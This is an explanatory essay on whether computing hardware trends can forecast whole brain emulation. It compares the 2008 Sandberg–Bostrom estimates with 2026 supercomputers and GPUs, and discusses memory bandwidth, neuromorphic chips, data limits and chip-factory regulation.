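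Together, the first three rows of the table account for a factor of 40. The remaining factor of 26 amounts to a doubling every 1.7 years. The buyer also has to pay for the second chip.

Even the trends at fixed precision include some one-off gains. Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for early GPUs, which had no 16-bit circuits, so their 16-bit trend includes the gain from switching to shorter numbers. Their 32-bit trend includes a tensor-core format that keeps only 10 binary digits of a number's fraction, compared with 23 in a true 32-bit number. When Epoch AI introduced its own hardware database, it put the growth in raw operations per second at about 20% a year, or a doubling every 3.8 years, with further gains from tensor cores and lower precision.

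### Joining chips together

Packaging two chips as one adds computing power but also adds silicon, so it lowers the cost of computing mainly by reducing waste. If defects fall at random on a wafer, with $d$ defects per unit of area, the share of chips of area $A$ that escape them is

$$Y = e^{-dA}$$

If there is one defect per 10 square centimetres, 45% of 8-square-centimetre chips, which are close to the largest that lithography machines can print, would be free of defects, compared with 67% of chips half that size. A manufacturer that tests the small chips before joining them would need about a third less silicon for each working product.

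The real saving is smaller because large chips already include spare parts. The full design of Nvidia's H100 chip has 18,432 basic 32-bit processing units, but the products use at most 16,896, so Nvidia can switch off defective ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the production of AI chips in 2025, rather than the supply of processor chips.

### Energy

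Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that operations per joule double every two years. The H100 reached 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per watt doubled faster, every 1.57 years, for the best Nvidia GPU of each year, but memory bandwidth per watt took 3.9 years to double.

Ho and colleagues quoted a doubling time of 2.7 years for recent GPUs, so estimates differ by more than a year. The IEEE roadmap projects that little of this gain will come from transistors, so designers would have to keep finding savings like the tensor core.

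### More machines and more money

A project can also buy more processors. This makes a computation faster but no cheaper, since a thousand processors cost about a thousand times as much as one. The speed-up also has a ceiling, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction $s$ of the work can't be split, $N$ processors speed it up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

With $s$ at 1%, even a million processors give a speed-up of less than 100.

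Brain emulation divides up well because each processor can simulate its own group of neurons. But the neurons have to exchange signals, and some of these arrive within a fraction of a millisecond. If processors have to exchange messages every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, a real-time emulation needs 10,000 exchanges a second, so each round of calculation and messaging must fit into 100 microseconds. Adding processors shortens the calculation but not the time a message takes to cross the machine.

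Most of the recent growth in AI computing comes from larger budgets. In Epoch AI's sales data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from $3.8 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for three-quarters of the growth in computing. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has quadrupled each year, to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

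Spending on AI chips rose 56% in the year to late 2025. It can't keep growing at that rate, because the chips would cost as much as the world's entire economic output in about 14 years. Money spent on AI also doesn't pay for brain emulation. In the forecasting formula, a tenfold larger budget brings the date of brain emulation forward by one decade time, but someone has to fund that budget.

### Better software

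In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that as transistors stop shrinking, the most promising gains are in software, algorithms and hardware design. Their best-known example is a program that multiplies two large matrices. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, rewriting the program from Python to C made it 47 times faster, and full optimisation made it 62,806 times faster.

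Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, gives the steps for a classroom version of the exercise. Schardl was one of the co-authors of the 2020 paper, and the total gain is similar. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, so the program has to do about 137 billion multiplications and additions:

| Change to the program | Running time (seconds) | Gain from this step | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
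| Python | 21,042 | – | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 18 |
| Loops reordered to read memory in sequence | 178 | 6.5 | 118 |
| Compiler's optimisation settings turned on | 54.6 | 3.3 | 385 |
| Work shared among processor cores | 3.04 | 18 | 6,921 |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 16,197 |
| Compiler told to handle several numbers per instruction | 0.70 | 1.9 | 30,272 |
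| The same kind of instructions chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 53,292 |

Much of the early gain comes from how computers run each language. According to lecture slides from UC Riverside, a compiler translates C directly into the processor's instructions, while another program interprets Python as it runs. Dividing the matrices into blocks lets the processor reuse numbers while they are still in its fast local memory.

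The final version reaches 42% of the processor's peak speed, so this method could gain at most another factor of 2.4. The hardware argument already includes these gains, because it is based on the number of operations an emulation needs and the peak speed that money can buy, with no capacity wasted. Optimising the code only brings a real machine closer to that peak. To beat the forecast, programmers would need an algorithm that uses fewer operations.

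Programmers also have to redo some of this work when the hardware changes. Schardl found that the divided-up program reached only 2.7% of peak performance on a newer machine, compared with 12.6% on the older one, whose peak was less than a fifth as high. Rewriting the program's innermost part made it 21 times faster.

Established brain simulators such as NEST already run compiled code on many processors, so they have already taken the largest steps in the table. The abstract of *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* describes gains of this kind as "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and subject to diminishing returns.

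Gains that do not need smaller transistors can still be large where enough people pay for them. In the year to November 2026, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to Epoch AI, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of 1.8 presumably came from better software and from chips and memory suited to the task. Far fewer engineers work on brain simulation than on AI.

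### Why a brain is a poor fit for an AI chip

A program can run no faster than its data arrive:

$$\text{speed} = \min(\text{peak speed},\ \text{bandwidth} \times \text{operations per byte})$$

The H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its main memory, so it must do about 300 operations for every byte it reads to reach its peak speed. In a simulation of simple neurons, each signal arriving at a synapse might require two operations and four bytes of data, or half an operation per byte. The chip would then run at about 1/600 of its peak speed.

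AI companies get around this by fetching a number once and using it for many customers' requests. An emulation of one brain can't do that, because each synapse has its own strength and affects only one connection. Tensor cores don't help much either, because each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others. A matrix of all possible connections would be almost all zeros, with the other entries scattered in no convenient pattern.

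The relevant trend for this kind of emulation is memory bandwidth per dollar. At the rate Nvidia's GPUs have improved, a thousandfold increase would take 92 years, compared with 25 years for 32-bit arithmetic. The 92-year estimate may be too pessimistic, because these prices are for chips suited to AI, and designers of a dedicated machine could spend less on arithmetic and more on memory.

More detailed models, which calculate the currents through each part of a neuron, do more arithmetic per byte. But they also need more precision, because they add up many tiny changes. Suppose a neuron's voltage is −65 millivolts and rising by 1 millivolt per millisecond. If the program updates it every 0.025 milliseconds, each update should add 0.025 millivolts. Near 65, the standard 16-bit format can only represent steps of 0.0625, so the computer rounds every update away and the voltage never changes.

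In a 32-bit format, the steps are about 8,000 times finer and the problem disappears. Programmers can also use a longer format only for the running totals, or round up or down at random so that the errors tend to cancel. So an emulation may not need 64 bits everywhere, but it can't simply adopt the 4-bit arithmetic of AI chips.

If brain emulation does need 64-bit precision, the trend towards faster GPUs has recently reversed at Nvidia. The 64-bit speed of its leading GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and then fell, because the company used the space for tensor cores instead. AMD kept its 64-bit circuits, and its best GPU of 2025 is 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at that precision.

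### Brain-inspired chips

Neuromorphic chips deal with the memory problem by storing each group of neurons and its synapses in memory next to a small processor. The processors send messages only when neurons fire. If neurons fire once a second and the simulation advances in steps of a millisecond, updating only the synapses that receive a signal avoids about 99.9% of updates. Good conventional simulators also do this, and estimates of computing needs that multiply synapses by firing rates already include this saving.

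Intel's Loihi 2 chip, introduced in 2021, holds up to a million simple neurons. In 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a machine with 1,152 of these chips. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts, or about 2.3 microwatts per neuron. Matching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 75 such machines and about 200 kilowatts.

Counting synapses gives a worse result, because Hala Point has about 110 synapses per neuron, while a human neuron has thousands. Emulating 100 trillion synapses, a low estimate for a human brain, would take about 780 of these machines and 2 megawatts of power, compared with about 20 watts for a real brain.

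SpiNNaker 2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, is more flexible. Each chip has 152 small general-purpose processors, so researchers can program the neuron model they want. Each processor can simulate about 1,000 simple neurons, which gives about 150,000 per chip. A machine at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States can simulate about 175 million. These numbers are lower for more complicated neurons, because each takes more memory and computing time.

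In *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware* (2020), Rhodes and colleagues used the first SpiNNaker to simulate a square millimetre of cortex, with 77,000 neurons and 0.3 billion synapses, in real time. The simulation used about a tenth of the energy needed on conventional supercomputers and roughly as much as on modern GPUs. SpiNNaker's chips were made with a 130 nm process, many generations behind the GPUs, so their specialised design made up for much larger transistors.

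The lead in speed ended two years later, when Kurth and colleagues ran the same model faster than real time on a single conventional server (*Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*). Neuromorphic designers could move to a newer manufacturing process, but they would have to spread the cost of a leading-edge chip over far fewer customers than Nvidia has.

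## Dates for brain emulation computed from hardware trends

The best-known dates for brain emulation come from Sandberg and Bostrom, who calculated in 2008 when a project with $1 million could afford a fast enough computer. Their dates range from 2008 to 2201, depending on how much biological detail the emulation needs and which hardware trend continues. The earliest dates can now be compared with real machines.

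### What the 2008 tables contain

For each level of detail, they counted the things a computer would have to keep track of, then multiplied by the operations per update and the updates per second. At the level they call electrophysiology, for example, each of $10^{11}$ neurons consists of about 10,000 compartments, small pieces of the cell with their own voltage. Each compartment takes 1,000 operations per update and needs 10,000 updates a second:

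$$10^{15} \times 10^3 \times 10^4 = 10^{22} \text{ FLOPS}$$

The tables give these requirements and the earliest year in which $1 million would meet them:

| Level of emulation | Items to track | FLOPS needed | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers | Year, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | $10^{13}$ connections | $10^{15}$ | 2023 | 2008 | Already |
| Spiking neurons | $10^{15}$ connections | $10^{18}$ | 2042 | 2019 | 2019 |
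| Electrophysiology | $10^{15}$ compartments | $10^{22}$ | 2068 | 2033 | 2019 |
| Metabolism | $10^{18}$ concentrations | $10^{25}$ | 2087 | 2044 | 2029 |
| Proteins | $10^{19}$ concentrations | $10^{26}$ | 2093 | 2048 | 2034 |
| States of protein complexes | $10^{20}$ states | $10^{27}$ | 2100 | 2052 | 2038 |
| Locations of protein complexes | $10^{21}$ states | $10^{30}$ | 2119 | 2063 | 2043 |
| Single molecules | $10^{25}$ molecules | $10^{43}$ | 2201 | 2111 | 2069 |

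The table gives $10^{18}$ FLOPS for spiking neurons, a tenth of what its inputs imply. It lists $10^{15}$ connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates a second, which multiply to $10^{19}$ FLOPS. Later writers quote the $10^{18}$ figure.

Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if electrophysiological models are detailed enough, human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulation of simple mammals' brains one or two decades earlier.

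### Where the growth rates came from

The dates for ordinary computers rest on decades of price data. Instructions per second per dollar had grown tenfold every 5.6 years, and floating-point speed slightly more slowly, which gives a decade time of 6.4 years. In millions of FLOPS (MFLOPS) per dollar, the formula is

$$2.33 \times 10^{(t-2007)/6.4}$$

For supercomputers they started from Roadrunner, the fastest machine of 2008, which reached 1.026 petaflops ($1.026 \times 10^{15}$ FLOPS) and cost about $100 million:

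$$10.26 \times 10^{(t-2008)/3.7}$$

The 3.7 years in this formula is a weak point. It comes from the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers. The data used gave speeds but no prices, so the formula treats growth in speed as growth in speed per dollar. But supercomputers had been getting faster partly because each new one contained more processors, and more processors cost more money.

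For evidence that growth would continue, they used the industry's roadmap, the 2007 ITRS. They considered its projections fairly certain up to 2016, and it listed research problems to solve for the trend to continue until 2022. They admitted that this was a short horizon for brain emulation, and that better chips might not improve supercomputers to the same degree. Of the 16 processor dates in their table, only 2008 and 2019 fall before 2022. For later decades, they relied on a list of possible successor devices and the precedent of earlier changes in technology.

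They also cite a 2004 study by Erik DeBenedictis, which is harder to reconcile with the table. DeBenedictis expected heat to limit the largest conventional machines to between $10^{18}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOPS. He estimated the best achievable price at 5 to 8 trillion FLOPS per dollar per year, counting electricity and a share of the purchase price. At that price, emulation at the electrophysiology level would cost $1.25 billion to $2 billion a year. In the table, a $1 million machine can run it in 2033, at less than a thousandth of that amount.

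### A hundredfold slip

The supercomputer dates don't match their stated budget either. By the formula, $1 million bought $1.026 \times 10^{13}$ FLOPS in 2008, so a machine for spiking neurons becomes affordable in

$$2008 + 3.7 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{10^{18}}{1.026 \times 10^{13}}\right) = 2008 + 3.7 \times 4.99 \approx 2026$$

The table gives 2019. That is the right answer for a project with $100 million:

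$$2008 + 3.7 \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{10^{18}}{1.026 \times 10^{15}}\right) = 2008 + 3.7 \times 2.99 \approx 2019$$

A budget of $100 million also reproduces the other seven dates in the column, apart from rounding. The calculation most likely started with Roadrunner's total speed and left out the division by its price. The column for ordinary computers does match its formula at $1 million.

The slip is clearest in the adjustment for larger budgets. For a "Manhattan project" with $1 billion, the report subtracts 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates, which puts a machine able to emulate spiking neurons in 2008. At Roadrunner's price per petaflop, $1 billion would have bought 10 petaflops that year, a hundredth of the requirement.

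Correcting the column adds 7.4 years to each date. The date for electrophysiology-level emulation on a $1 million budget moves from 2033 to 2041, so the conclusion about mid-century still holds if each tenfold improvement continues to take 3.7 years. On the slower trend for ordinary computers, the conclusion barely holds, and only with a $1 billion budget, which brings the date forward 19.1 years, from 2068 to 2049.

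### The forecasts against 2026 prices

The two formulas diverge widely by 2026. The one for ordinary computers implies about 2.3 GFLOPS (billion FLOPS) per dollar, and the one for supercomputers implies about 750.

El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024, is a fair test because the TOP500 ranks machines by the same benchmark as in 2008. The benchmark, Linpack, measures how fast a machine solves a large system of equations with 64-bit numbers. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report on the November 2026 list, gives El Capitan's speed as 1.809 exaflops ($1.809 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPS). The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts the typical cost of such a machine at $600 million, which works out at about 3 GFLOPS per dollar.

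How this compares with AI and gaming chips depends heavily on numerical precision. The table below uses approximate peak speeds and assumes $40,000 for Nvidia's B200 and the launch price of about $2,000 for its RTX 5090 gaming card. Neither price includes the rest of the computer.

| Forecast or machine | Precision | GFLOPS per dollar | Cost of $10^{18}$ FLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 formula for supercomputers | 64-bit | 750 | $1.3 million |
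| 2008 formula for ordinary computers | 64-bit | 2.3 | $440 million |
| El Capitan | 64-bit | 3 | $330 million |
| B200 | 64-bit | 1 | $1 billion |
| B200 | 32-bit | 2 | $500 million |
| RTX 5090 | 32-bit | 50 | $20 million |
| B200 | 16-bit | 60 | $16 million |
| B200, skipping zeros | 4-bit | 500 | $2 million |

The supercomputer formula was too optimistic by a factor of about 250 for 64-bit arithmetic. Real machines fall slightly short of its forecast even with 4-bit arithmetic, which is far too coarse to represent a neuron's voltage. The cautious formula predicted El Capitan closely, and gaming cards beat its forecast about 20-fold if 32-bit arithmetic is enough. Correcting for inflation, as Sandberg and Bostrom did with their own data, would raise the performance per dollar of all the real machines by a bit more than half.

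From Roadrunner to El Capitan, speed rose almost 1,800-fold in 16 years, but the price rose sixfold. Speed per dollar therefore grew about 290-fold, or tenfold every 6.5 years. This is almost exactly the rate found for ordinary computers, so supercomputer speed grew faster mostly because budgets and the number of processors grew.

Their third formula is for a project that could get time on a machine like the one ranked 500th. It is printed in FLOPS, but its numbers make sense only in MFLOPS. It implies 350 petaflops for 2026. According to 翁, the 500th machine in November 2026 reached 2.857 petaflops, about 1/120 of that. The speed of the 500th-ranked machine grew tenfold every 7.4 years from 2008, while the formula has it growing tenfold every 3.9 years.

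Part of that shortfall reflects where money for hardware is spent. TOP500 (2026) announced that turnover on its list had fallen to a historic low. Only 27 of the 500 systems were new, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). The organisers think new hardware is going into AI clusters, which rarely appear on the list. A brain emulation project could in principle use one of these clusters, so the list understates the computing power available.

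The forecast was least accurate for memory. Emulating a brain at the level of spiking neurons needs 8,000 terabytes, so doing it on a $1 million budget in 2019 implied a price of $125 per terabyte. The same trend implies about $5 by 2026. Working memory cost a few dollars per gigabyte in 2019, or a few thousand per terabyte, and it isn't cheaper now. The forecast price was therefore too low by a factor of at least 20 for 2019 and several hundred for today. Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted a tenfold fall in price every 4.8 years to data that came mostly from before DRAM growth slowed.

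### Dates with slower growth

Emulating a brain at the level of electrophysiology instead of spiking neurons takes 10,000 times as much computing power. Hardware would need 15 years to improve that much at a decade time of 3.7 years, 26 years at 6.4, and 34 years at 8.5, the recent rate for 32-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-centre chips. If computing per dollar improved only as fast as imec expects logic density to grow, doubling every seven years, the decade time would be about 23 years and the same improvement would take about 94.

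The next table starts from El Capitan's 3 GFLOPS per dollar in 2026 and gives the project $1 billion:

| Level of emulation | Decade time 3.7 years | 6.4 years | 8.5 years | 23.4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neurons | Affordable now | Affordable now | Affordable now | Affordable now |
| Electrophysiology | 2039 | 2049 | 2056 | 2108 |
| Metabolism | 2050 | 2068 | 2081 | 2179 |
| Locations of protein complexes | 2069 | 2100 | 2124 | 2296 |

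A project with $1 million would have to wait three more decade times, or between 11 and 70 years. Using 16-bit arithmetic throughout would shorten a project's wait by about 1.3 decade times, because the B200 is about 20 times cheaper per operation at that precision. The last column is deliberately pessimistic because it leaves out all gains from better chip design, but it also leaves out rising wafer prices, which would push the dates later.

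Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that exact numbers weren't necessary, because a tenfold error in the complexity of the brain "only adds circa 5 years to the estimate". A hundredfold mistake of their own partly supports this, since it moved the dates by only 7.4 years.

But the five years is just the decade time, the time hardware takes to improve tenfold, so the argument depends on the trend. If the decade time is 23 years, the same tenfold error shifts the forecast by 23 years, and a hundredfold error shifts it by 46. Knowing what hardware a brain emulation needs therefore matters more when hardware improves slowly.

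The errors are also much larger than tenfold, because no one yet knows how detailed an emulation needs to be. For levels of detail up to the locations of protein complexes, the estimates span 15 powers of ten, which corresponds to 56 years of hardware improvement at the faster of the two growth rates and 96 years at the slower.

The decade time, meaning the time a tenfold improvement takes, is also uncertain. For ordinary computers, *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* estimates it at 5.6 years, with a 95% range of 3.5 to 8.7 years. The paper's table gives 2068 as the year when $1 million would buy enough computing power for an emulation at the electrophysiology level, but applying the 95% range to its formula puts the date anywhere between 2045 and 2102.

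### What a brain would need on current machines

The hardware section of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* assesses what existing machines could run and gives no dates. It considers two scenarios. The simple one uses neurons that add up their inputs and fire when the total reaches a threshold. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments, models its ion channels, and lets synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use.

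Schons, who led that project, gives hardware figures for the simplest kind of neuron in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Together the two sources suggest roughly the following:

| Organism | Neurons | Hardware to run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | One GPU |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | One GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 20 GPUs, with 1–2 terabytes of memory and 5–10 petaflops |
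| Human | 86 billion | About 20,000 GPUs, with 1–3 petabytes of memory and 10 exaflops |

According to the 2025 report, even the more complex scenario for the human brain is feasible on a cluster like Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 H100 processors. Colossus has a theoretical peak of about $10^{20}$ FLOPS at 16 bits, a hundredth of the requirement in the 2008 table for emulation at the level of electrophysiology. The 2025 requirement is lower mainly because the model has fewer compartments. At five per neuron, it has about 430 billion, over 2,000 times fewer than in 2008.

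Nobody has shown that five are enough. According to the 2025 report, very detailed models might need hundreds. Both of its scenarios leave out the lasting changes in synapses that store memories, so an emulation built this way could not learn anything new. They also omit hormones and other chemical signals that act across the brain, and glia, the cells that surround and support neurons.

In 2008, memory looked like the easy part and processing the hard part. Now the 2025 report names memory capacity and the connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for a mammalian brain. Its growth rates for the past few decades, converted to decade times, show why:

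| What improves | Growth every two years | Decade time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak processing speed | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6-fold | 9.8 |
| Bandwidth between chips | 1.4-fold | 13.7 |

Memory capacity has lagged behind speed too. El Capitan has 42,400 times the speed of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory. It exceeds the $10^{18}$ FLOPS that the 2008 table lists for emulating a brain at the level of spiking neurons, but its 5.4 petabytes of memory would hold only two-thirds of the data for that emulation.

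Sandberg and Bostrom warned that storage capacity was growing faster than the speed at which computers could read it, and that emulations might need many processors, each with its own memory. But they included no figure for bandwidth in their tables, even though they expected an emulation to update most of its data at every step. For spiking neurons, that means going through 8,000 terabytes a thousand times a second, or $8 \times 10^{18}$ bytes per second, which would take the memory bandwidth of 2.4 million H100s.

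If the program updates each synapse only when it receives a signal, about once a second, about 2,400 H100s would provide enough bandwidth in the ideal case. But storing the 8,000 terabytes would take 100,000 H100s, at 80 gigabytes each, so memory capacity becomes the constraint. Schons estimates 20,000 GPUs, mainly because his estimate of the data is several times smaller.

LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the November 2026 list, gives a rough idea of how much irregular memory access slows a computer. Xinhua reports 2.198 exaflops on Linpack but only 22 petaflops, or 1% of that speed, on HPCG, a benchmark that uses matrices that are mostly zeros. A matrix of a brain's connections is also mostly zeros, so a machine could meet a FLOPS requirement on paper and still run the emulation far too slowly.

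### The Fudan simulation

In the largest test so far, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs in 2024. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. The GPUs spent much of that time waiting for messages from one another.

The network was also much simpler than a brain. Its neurons had 600 synapses on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as real neurons have. The team had no wiring diagram to copy, so they inferred the connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, at a resolution far too coarse to show single cells.

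Simulating the full number of synapses in real time would require a speed-up of 600 to 1,200 times, if the computation grows in proportion to the number of synapses. If communication is the bottleneck and keeps improving at its historical rate, achieving that speed-up would take about 40 years. At the historical rate for processing speed, it would take about 12 years. Better software could shorten either estimate, since brain simulation has only recently moved to large GPU clusters and has received far less effort than training AI models on them.

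The expense of moving data may be less of an obstacle than the delay. In a workshop talk, *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023) puts the cost of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. If each neuron fires once a second and the machine has to send every signal to 1,000 processors as an 8-byte message, the network must carry about 5.5 million gigabits per second. That would take $55 million of equipment, compared with roughly $800 million for 20,000 GPUs at $40,000 each. Andregg thinks the whole problem may be easier than people assume if a circuit-level simulation is enough, but he warns that most estimates overlook communication.

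### Hardware that arrived before the data

The mouse brain is the clearest test of the hardware argument. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that it has a thousandth of the synapses of a human brain, which makes each date for ordinary computers 19 years earlier. By 2023, $1 million should therefore have bought enough hardware to run a spiking model of a mouse brain. Schons estimates that this takes about 20 GPUs, which would cost around $800,000 today. The hardware forecast was accurate to within a few years, but no one has yet emulated a mouse brain.

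The worm is an even better example, with only about 300 neurons. Schons notes that a 1980s chip could simulate 2,000 simple neurons, and biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986. But nobody has produced a convincing emulation, because the diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes while it is held still, because no tracking software can follow the cells when it crawls freely.

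Researchers have mapped all the connections among the roughly 140,000 neurons in the fruit fly's brain. In 2024, a group at Berkeley used this map to build a model that reproduces the fly's response to sugar and some of its grooming. They had to silence most of the simulated brain to keep it from interfering.

In 2008 the expected obstacles were computing power and money for scanning facilities. The 2025 report instead describes current models as "severely data-constrained". Records of both brain structure and activity from the same animal are extremely rare, and they usually lack the molecular details that would help set the strength of each connection.

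One can also extrapolate the trend in brain recording. In the 1980s, electrodes sampled perhaps five cells 200 times a second, or 1,000 measurements a second. Optical methods now sample a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second, which is a tenfold increase every 9.3 years. Schons estimates that recording a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion measurements a second, which the trend would reach around 2080.

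That date is even less reliable than the hardware dates. It is based on only two data points, and the methods that work on a million cells near the surface of a mouse's brain can't reach deep into a human brain. Researchers may also find a way around the problem by learning to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules. Progress can be too abrupt for a trend line to predict, as it has been for wiring diagrams. PATHFINDER, a program Google released in 2025, reportedly made checking the traced neurons 84 times faster.

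Schons expects emulations of fly-sized brains in three to eight years and, if those succeed, the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The human emulation would be a generic brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience organisation in Seattle, also estimates a few decades, but its article draws on the same project, so its estimate is hardly independent.

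These dates happen to be close to the 2042 and 2049 from the hardware formulas. The agreement means little, because Schons based his on how long it would take to collect the data and validate emulations of smaller brains first.

### Slowing emulation by limiting chip factories

If emulation needs much more computing power, restricting the supply of chips can delay it. Gwern argues in *Slowing Moore's Law* that emulation depends on Moore's Law continuing, which in turn depends on mass production in advanced factories. These factories are so expensive that only a few companies can build them, so a government, or several acting together, could regulate them.

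Gwern's argument rests mainly on the cost of chip factories. He cites about $1.5 billion for one in 1998 and $20 billion for a planned TSMC factory in 2017. Evading the rules by building many small factories wouldn't work, because each chip would be far more expensive, which is the outcome the regulator wants. He argues that small groups such as terrorists couldn't achieve the same effect, and he leaves open whether a delay would be desirable. He is interested in the order of events, since slower hardware would make AI designed from scratch more likely to arrive before emulation.

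A freeze on computing per dollar would delay only the levels of emulation that are not yet affordable. Gwern took his dates from the 2008 table, which put emulation of spiking neurons in 2019 and of single molecules in 2111. Machines that can emulate a brain's spiking neurons now exist. 翁 cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing equals more than 15 million H100s. If each human brain needs 20,000 H100s at the simplest level, that is enough to run 750 brains, so closing every chip factory tomorrow would not prevent the hardware for that level from existing.

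The argument is stronger for electrophysiology as the 2008 report defined it. At 16-bit precision, all 15 million processors together would only just reach $10^{22}$ FLOPS, so a freeze would matter if the data and models were ready first. If the data and models take until the 2040s, the first decade or more of a freeze might delay emulation very little.

Gwern wrote that nobody had seriously tried to slow Moore's Law. American export controls have since provided a partial test by cutting China off from the most advanced American processors. The supercomputing centre in Shenzhen responded by building LineShine, which uses about 45,000 Chinese processors with 304 cores each and no GPUs. It has topped the TOP500 since June 2026. This doesn't refute Gwern's argument, because the controls were never meant to limit the world's supply of chips, but it suggests that a regulator would have to cover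 every country able to build its own chips.
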